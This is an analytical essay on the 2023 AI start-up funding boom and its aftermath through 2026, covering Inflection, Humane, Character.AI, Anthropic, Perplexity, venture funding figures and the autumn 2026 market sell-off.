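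Some small companies coped. Hebbia, which made AI software for office work, faced a four-month wait and ran minor projects on a server in a closet in its Manhattan office. Burke noted that Midjourney, a leader in image generation, hadn't needed venture money. But a company that wanted to build a large general-purpose model needed thousands of chips at once, and in 2023 it usually needed a very rich backer to get them.

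Chips were scarce again in 2026. Goldman (2026) reported in April that even Nvidia's researchers were short of GPUs, and The Information's *Inside the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) described start-ups desperate for capacity in May. The largest AI start-ups had trouble too. Anthropic began restricting use of its tools at busy times in March, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*.

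### A chatbot and a pin

Griffith had tried Inflection's chatbot, Pi, over a weekend around its release in early May, almost two months before the company announced the $1.3 billion. Inflection had hired about 600 part-time "teachers", including therapists, to help train Pi to be a supportive companion. Pi was free, but Suleyman told her that some users might eventually pay.

Pi was good at small, specific tasks. It gave Griffith detailed suggestions about films, cooking and gardening that would have been hard to find on Google. On Monday morning, when she had too much to do and couldn't get started, it had her list her remaining tasks and put them in order. In her piece, which the NZ Herald reprinted, she wrote that the advice was obvious, like something from a self-help article, "but it was tailored specifically to me — and it worked".

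Pi was worse at remembering. It forgot parts of the conversation and accused her of holding opinions she hadn't expressed, though it apologized when she pointed this out. When she tried to pick a fight, it stayed relentlessly balanced, and many of its replies were long but empty.

The psychologist Sherry Turkle told Griffith that "the performance of empathy is not empathy". Adam Miner, a Stanford researcher and licensed psychologist, pointed out that no licensing board oversees a chatbot. Suleyman said Pi would urge people to get professional help if they talked of harming themselves or others. One reporter's weekend with Pi couldn't establish how reliably it did so, or whether enough people would pay for a kind chatbot to justify spending over $1.2 billion on chips.

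Humane had a clearer plan for making money. Its Ai Pin was a small device worn on the chest that took spoken commands and could project a menu onto the wearer's palm with a laser. Two former Apple employees, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, had spent five years and $240 million developing it, and investors valued the company at $850 million before it had released a product. Griffith and Tripp Mickle profiled the company in *Silicon Valley's Big, Bold Sci-Fi Bet* (2023), just before the pin went on sale.

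The pin could make calls, send texts, take photos, translate a conversation and summarize messages. It could also follow a conversation from one question to the next and change a single word in a dictated message, which the article presented as an advance on Siri and Alexa. Video and object recognition were planned for later. When a designer demonstrated object recognition by asking how much sugar was in a chocolate chip cookie, the pin misidentified the cookie as oatmeal raisin and couldn't find the answer.

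The device was meant to free people from their phones. After months of wearing their pins all day, the founders still hadn't given up their phones, but Chaudhri said, "We're using them differently."

Humane expected to sell about 100,000 pins in the first year at $699 each, plus $24 a month. Even if every buyer had subscribed for all twelve months, the company would have taken in just under $99 million, well under half of what it had raised. Supporters compared the pin to the first iPod, a clumsy device that led to something better, but Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI and had invested in Humane, said more cautiously that it might prove "a bridge too far". Humane stopped selling the pin in February 2025.

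### The companies that AI didn't save

Humane could still raise money in 2023, but many older start-ups couldn't. *From unicorns to zombies, tech startups run out of time and money* (Griffith, 2023), published on 7 December, opened with four companies that had failed within six weeks. WeWork, which rented out shared offices, had raised more than $11 billion as a private company, and the other three about $2.4 billion between them. One of those three was Olive AI, a health care company that failed despite having "AI" in its name.

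Hopin, another start-up in the article, had raised more than $1.6 billion and was once valued at $7.6 billion, but in August it sold its main business for $15 million. That is 0.2 percent of the old valuation, though the sale didn't cover the whole company.

PitchBook counted about 3,200 American venture-backed companies that had gone out of business during the year, after raising a combined $27.2 billion. By coincidence, PitchBook estimated that generative AI companies raised almost exactly the same amount worldwide in 2023, although the failed companies had raised theirs over many years. PitchBook warned that its count was probably too low, because many start-ups close without telling anyone. The count also excluded failed companies that had gone public, such as WeWork, or had found a buyer, such as Hopin.

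Because of those exclusions, the companies in the count are largely different from the famous ones. The average closed start-up in PitchBook's data had raised $8.5 million, so most were far from being unicorns. Carta's data gives a better picture of larger start-ups. Of the start-ups on its platform that had raised at least $10 million, 87 had shut down by October, twice as many as in all of 2022.

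Griffith wrote that the AI boom had masked the industry's gloom. Subtracting AI funding from total funding gives an estimate of the boom's effect. The full-year rows below use Crunchbase figures from Tech Brew (2024) and Intelligent CIO APAC, and the third-quarter rows use the PitchBook figures in McBride's article.

| Worldwide venture funding | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year, all start-ups | $462 billion | $285 billion | −38% |
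| Full year, AI | $45.2 billion | $49.8 billion | +10% |
| Full year, everyone else | $417 billion | $235 billion | −44% |
| Third quarter, all start-ups | $106 billion | $73 billion | −31% |
| Third quarter, AI | $14.1 billion | $17.9 billion | +27% |
| Third quarter, everyone else | $92 billion | $55 billion | −40% |

AI made the funding decline look six percentage points smaller over the year and nine points smaller in the third quarter. The totals still showed a severe downturn, so AI obscured it mainly by drawing press coverage. According to Reuters' *US startup funding drops 30% in 2023 despite AI frenzy* (2024), one in every three dollars invested in US start-ups went to AI companies, yet total funding fell by almost 30 percent to $170.6 billion, less than half the 2021 figure.

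On 18 December, Griffith discussed the failures with Ari Shapiro in NPR's *Once valued at billions of dollars, more tech startups are failing*. Start-ups often fail, she said, but usually while they are still working out what business to be in, not after reaching a valuation of $1 billion. She blamed the amount of money that had poured into venture capital, which had grown eightfold in a decade as outside investors looked for the next Facebook or Google.

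Much of that money had gone into untested business models, such as gig work and crypto, that didn't work well. Investors had also assumed that the rapid adoption of technology during the pandemic would continue. Parts of this explanation also fit AI, although Griffith didn't apply it there. Inflection was spending over $1 billion on chips before it knew whether people would pay for Pi. Griffith thought the damage to the wider economy would be limited, because venture capital was still a small part of it.

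When Shapiro asked what she expected in 2024, Griffith predicted "two different narratives", in which certain AI companies would attract plenty of money and hype while other start-ups kept struggling. She also expected "a lot more of these kind of high-profile, surprising failures". She said companies had spent two years cutting staff to avoid raising money in a bad market, and were now running out of cash.

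## What happened to the companies and predictions, 2024 to 2026

The valuations of three start-ups from the 2023 boom rose many times over. Most of the others grew more modestly, stalled, or lost their founders and technology to a larger company. The table lists each company's valuation in 2022 or 2023, followed by a later valuation or the event that decided its future.

| Company | Valuation in 2022–23 | What followed |
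|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | about $29 billion | $852 billion, including new money, in March 2026 |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion before new money | $380 billion, including new money, in February 2026 |
| Perplexity | about $150 million | $20 billion in September 2025 |
| LangChain | not reported | $1.25 billion in October 2025 |
| Mobius AI | about $100 million | Became Ideogram; raised $80 million in February 2024 |
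| Dust | $30–40 million | Raised $16 million in June 2024 |
| Jasper | $1.5 billion | Cut its own valuation to about $1.2 billion in September 2023 |
| Stability AI | $1 billion | Founder left in March 2024; rescue funding in June 2024 |
| Inflection | $4 billion | Microsoft hired nearly all its staff in March 2024 |
| Humane | $850 million | HP bought its main assets for $116 million in February 2025 |
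| Character.AI | $1 billion | Founders left for Google in August 2024; bankrupt in October 2026 |

The link between Mobius and Ideogram is a strong inference. Ideogram, an image generator whose founders included former Google researchers, appeared in August 2023 with $16.5 million from Andreessen Horowitz and Index Ventures. The same two firms had made the offer for Mobius.

Jasper and Stability AI, which both became unicorns in October 2022, ran into trouble early. Jasper laid off staff in the summer of 2023 and replaced its chief executive. Stability AI ran up large debts to its suppliers, who forgave about $100 million when new investors took over in 2024. Eugenia Kuyda, who had turned down investors who wanted to back Replika, moved on to an app that lets people make small phone apps from text prompts, according to Platformer's *This founder isn't hiring junior engineers anymore*.

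### Anthropic and Perplexity

Griffith wrote about Anthropic again in February 2024. In the article, which OODA Loop excerpted, she reported five deals worth $7.3 billion within a year. The investment that she and Metz had reported as about $300 million in January 2023 had grown to $450 million by the time it closed that May. Accounting for the larger round reduces the error in their early valuation to about 10 percent.

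The article also showed that Amazon and Google had committed $6 billion, or 82 percent of the total. At least one of the five deals was the kind of round trip Burke had described. The largest venture deal was $750 million from Menlo Ventures. The Information reported that this round valued Anthropic at $15 billion before the investment, more than three times its valuation that spring.

Anthropic's valuation had reached $61.5 billion by March 2025, Garfinkle (2025) reported in Fortune. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Raising $10 Billion at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was in talks to raise $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money. Mentat's *The number that outran the news* reports that the round closed on 12 February at $30 billion, for a valuation of $380 billion. The leaked pre-money valuation was therefore correct, but the amount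 raised was three times the reported figure. The $30 billion bought just under 8 percent of the company, whereas $450 million had bought about 10 percent in 2023.

By then, the companies had customers, who were missing from the 2023 articles. Mentat put Anthropic's annualized revenue at about $14 billion at the time of the February round and $47 billion by early May. Later that month, The Information (2026) estimated that Anthropic's revenue was at least 35 percent higher than OpenAI's.

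Despite its growth, Anthropic was still losing money. Fortune reported in November, in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, that a securities filing showed quarterly revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge on convertible notes. Anthropic had also committed to spend about $895 billion in the future, roughly 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

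Perplexity's valuation is harder to explain by its sales. Peers reported in *AI Investor Rush Harks Back to ZIRP Days* that the company received unsolicited offers in early 2024 valuing it at more than $1 billion, a month after it raised money at half that valuation. The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* put its 2024 revenue at $34 million and its cash burn at about $65 million. Investors nevertheless valued it at close to $14 billion in 2025, more than 400 times that revenue, when Nasdaq shares traded at about 6.5 times revenue. S&P Global (2026) counted nine funding rounds since 2024 and 62 investors. Perplexity has grown a great deal since 2023, but its valuation still depends mostly on customers it has yet to win.

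### Buying the people and leaving the company

In August 2024 Griffith and Metz described a new kind of deal where a large technology company paid a start-up to license its technology and hired its founders and many of its staff. The start-up used much of the money to pay off its investors. It then continued under its old name, usually without the people who had made it valuable. Three people who had worked on such deals told Griffith and Metz that the big companies wanted to avoid the regulatory scrutiny of a normal takeover (*New AI deal*).

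Microsoft started the trend with Inflection in March 2024, nine months after the start-up announced its $1.3 billion round. Amazon followed in June with Adept, which was building AI to operate other software. Humane's sale to HP was a more ordinary asset purchase, but it also moved a start-up's staff and technology into a larger company.

| Start-up | Raised from investors | Larger company's payment | Result for investors |
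|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | $1.3 billion | Microsoft, more than $650 million | Most got their money back |
| Adept | $414 million | Amazon, at least $330 million | Most got their money back |
| Character.AI | $193 million | Google, $2.7–3 billion | 2.5 times their money for the 2023 investors |
| Humane | $241 million | HP, $116 million | At most 48 cents on the dollar |

Microsoft's payment covers only half of what Inflection had raised. If the claim that most investors got their money back is true, either Inflection had a lot of unspent cash or the claim leaves out some of the biggest investors, one of which was Microsoft. Inflection planned to spend at least 95 percent of its 2023 funding on chips, so it is a little hard to believe that it had that much cash left, unless it abandoned the plan early.

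Mustafa Suleyman left Inflection AI to run Microsoft's consumer AI business. Griffith and Metz wrote that the people left behind at start-ups in such deals did not share in the proceeds. The investor Matt Turck complained that the deals meant founders, employees and investors no longer shared the same interests.

Humane's failure was much clearer. In June 2024, *'This Is Going to Be Painful'* (Mickle, 2024), which Mickle wrote with Griffith, reported that Humane had received about 10,000 orders for its pin by early April, against the 100,000 it had hoped to sell that year. At $699 each, 10,000 pins would bring in about $7 million, or about 3 percent of what investors had put in. The founders had warned staff that the reviews might be disappointing, and Humane was already talking to HP about a sale, according to The Star's reprint of the article, *'This is going to be painful'* (2024).

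The reviews were brutal. Lazzaro (2025) recalled in *The downfall of AI startup Humane reveals the perils* that daily returns eventually exceeded sales and that the company had warned of a fire risk in the charging case. Griffith and Mickle's 2023 profile had given readers some warning by describing the pin's mistake about a cookie. It had also included the company's sales target, but no order figures for comparison.

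Lazzaro gave HP's price as $166 million, which is probably a typo. Fortune's *HP is acquiring parts of AI Pin startup Humane for $116 million* (2025) had reported $116 million a day earlier, and Sacra's *Value In Wearables Lies In Software* gives the same figure. HP got Humane's software, more than 300 patents and patent applications, and the team. It did not want the pin, and customers' devices stopped working at the end of February 2025. The price was less than investors had put in, so under ordinary investment terms the founders would have received nothing for their shares.

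### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google to found Character.AI, which lets people chat with bots that imitate real or fictional characters. In 2023 it raised $150 million at a $1 billion valuation in a round led by Andreessen Horowitz. Seventeen months later it made a deal like Inflection's, and both founders returned to Google.

Griffith and Metz's sources put Google's payment at $3 billion, while later reports, including Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025), give the figure as $2.7 billion. About $2.5 billion bought out the shareholders. Character.AI's leaders told staff that the price was about $88 a share, 2.5 times what investors had paid in 2023, according to Slashdot's *Google Hires Character.AI Cofounders and Licenses Its Models*. Shazeer owned 30 to 40 percent of the company, so his part was $750 million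 to $1 billion.

What the employees received is less clear. techyes' *Google takes another startup out of the AI race*, a copy of a column from The Verge, reported that staff received cash for the shares they had already earned and would be paid the same price per share as they earned more. For this company, at least, that contradicts Griffith and Metz's general statement that the people left behind got nothing. About 30 researchers went to Google and roughly 140 people stayed. Everyone the columnist had talked to thought the company's days were "probably numbered".

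They turned out to be right two years later. Character.AI stopped building its own large models and concentrated on its app. Families sued over teenagers who had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots, and Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI were settling such cases. By then Shazeer was helping to lead work on Gemini, Google's main AI model.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reported that the company said in court papers that its business was unsustainable even without the legal costs. One company with an app that brought in little revenue is not enough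 evidence for the headline's claim about AI in general, but the lawsuits alone clearly did not cause the bankruptcy.

In December a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the auction for Character.ai's app, brand and models with a bid of just over $32 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) put the cash part at $24.7 million and the number of user accounts at 21 million, or a little over a dollar per account. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. The court still had to approve both deals at a hearing set for 7 and 8 December.

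The two bids together come to about 2 percent of what shareholders received from Google's money in 2024. The 2023 investors made two and a half times their money and left more than two years before the bankruptcy, so comparing the $1 billion valuation with the $32 million bid wrongly suggests that they lost nearly everything. The losses fell on whoever had a claim on the company after they left.

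### Lessin and Volpi

Sam Lessin's prediction that large, established companies would take nearly all the gains holds up well when measured in dollars. Between March 2023 and the end of October 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia together gained roughly $8 trillion in market value. The combined valuation of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about $33 billion to $1.2 trillion by early 2026, and part of that belongs to established companies. Microsoft, for example, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's reorganization in October 2025.

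Lessin's investment advice was less successful. If someone had put equal sums into all eleven companies in the table at the 2023 prices, the rise in value of OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity would have multiplied the total about 22 times, even if the other eight had become worthless. New share issues dilute an early investor's stake, so the actual return would be lower, but even a third of that would be more than seven times the original investment. The Nasdaq roughly doubled over the whole period, and Nvidia, if Lessin's advice covered it, rose about eightfold by October 2025.

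Most people could not make that bet, because OpenAI and its rivals chose their investors. The eleven companies also make start-up investing look better than it was, because reporters write about the start-ups that investors are fighting over. Buying shares in big technology companies was good advice for an ordinary saver, but a venture firm that could get into the right three deals would have given up a lot of money by following it.

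Mike Volpi's estimate that a start-up needed at least $500 million to develop a large language model was far too low for anyone trying to keep up with OpenAI. Character.AI and Adept stopped trying after raising less than that, as did Inflection after raising more than $1 billion. Dominic Perella, who took over Character.AI when its founders left, said that training the best models had become "insanely expensive", according to EM360Tech. Anthropic had raised over $67 billion by February 2026, according to HiringHello's *From Seed to $380B*.

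The opposing view, that training was getting cheaper, was also partly right. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of a strong model in late 2024 cost under $6 million, excluding staff, earlier experiments and chip purchases. The cost of matching the previous year's models kept falling, even as building the leading models became much more expensive. Cohere, on whose board Volpi sat, took a middle position by selling to businesses, but it had still raised well over $500 million by the summer of 2024.

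### Two narratives, and smaller teams

Griffith predicted that in 2024 some AI companies would get plenty of money while other start-ups kept failing, and she was mostly right. AI companies took about 46 percent of US venture funding that year, up from a third in 2023. Carta counted 966 shutdowns among start-ups on its platform, up from 769 the year before.

But AI companies were divided too. By August, Griffith and Metz were writing that the excitement had "cooled" as it became clear that some prominent AI start-ups would fail. Inflection, Adept, Character.AI, Stability AI and Humane had all been well funded. The forecast fits 2024 better if its lucky group means a few AI companies rather than AI companies in general, and Griffith had said "certain" ones.

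S&P Global found the same concentration two years later, with money going mainly to very large funding rounds for a few developers and to very young companies. AI companies raised over $200 billion in 2025, half of all technology funding. By then, newcomers such as Elon Musk's xAI had overtaken some of the early leaders.

In February 2025 Griffith reported on start-ups that needed less money. Gamma, which makes software for presentations and websites, had 28 employees and used AI tools to do much of the work. Its founder, Grant Lee, said that in an earlier generation the company would have had 200. The investor Terrence Rohan asked what would become of venture capital if the best companies needed much less of it. In *How A.I. Helped One Man (and His Brother)* (2026), Griffith described a more extreme case, a $1.8 billion company with two employees.

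These articles revise an assumption behind the 2023 coverage, that AI start-ups needed investors' money more than anything else. Companies that trained large models still did, but those that used other people's models could grow with a small staff and had less reason to sell shares.

### A $1.2 billion seed round

Discovery Loop shows that a company with a small team may still want a lot of money. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three other longtime Google researchers to build AI for science and engineering. On 2 December, *Our Seed Round* (Dean, 2026) announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had 43 people, which is about $28 million per person. By comparison, Dust raised $5 million in 2023, or $2.5 million for each of its two founders.

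The round was almost as large as PitchBook's original total for all generative AI investment in 2022. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led it. Radical's whole fund in January 2023 was $550 million, and a Khosla partner had warned about a "herd mentality" in 2023. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also invested in the start-up, which was founded by former Google employees.

Discovery Loop did not disclose a valuation, and its commercial plans were still undefined, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). If investors received a fifth of the company for their $1.2 billion, as is common in a seed round, they valued it at $6 billion. That would be sixty times the $100 million valuation of Mobius, the extreme case in 2023, which had four researchers and no settled product.

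Other research start-ups were raising large sums. Flapping Airplanes raised $180 million at a $1.5 billion valuation in January, according to an article that Low (2026) reposted. The article also quoted doubts that most such companies would ever make a profit.

Ordinary early rounds grew far less. In early December, AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*, a running list of AI deals, included a security company that had launched with $10 million and another with $35 million. Kernel, which runs web browsers for AI agents, had raised $22 million in its seed and Series A rounds combined, about what Perplexity was raising in March 2023. Few founders other than famous researchers can raise an enormous seed round.

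### The autumn 2026 sell-off

Discovery Loop closed its round while stock market investors were losing confidence in AI. The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent on 5 November, to about 12 percent below its October record. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to 24,187, which was still about twice its March 2023 level.

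This is some evidence for a bubble, but mainly in the companies that build and equip data centers. *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* (Cahn, 2026) argued that spending on data centers had become unsustainable while the technology had "never been stronger". Cahn invests in young AI companies, so he has a reason to separate the technology from the spending. The distinction is reasonable up to a point, because a chatbot can be useful even if someone overpaid for the chips. It is weaker for a company like Anthropic, which has promised to pay for hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of those chips.

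Start-up valuations also respond slowly, since they change only when a company sells shares. The Financial Times found in October 2025 that ten loss-making AI start-ups had gained close to $1 trillion in valuation within a year, according to OODA Loop's *'Of course it's a bubble'*. Nobody will know how much of that gain remains after the sell-off until those companies raise money again or list their shares.

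Only months after the spring shortage, AIAIAI.FYI carried a report from The Information that server sellers were offloading stock and chip rental rates were already falling. Lower rates help start-ups that rent their computing power, as most did in 2023, but hurt anyone who borrowed against chips, as the San Francisco Compute Group had planned to, because the collateral is worth less.
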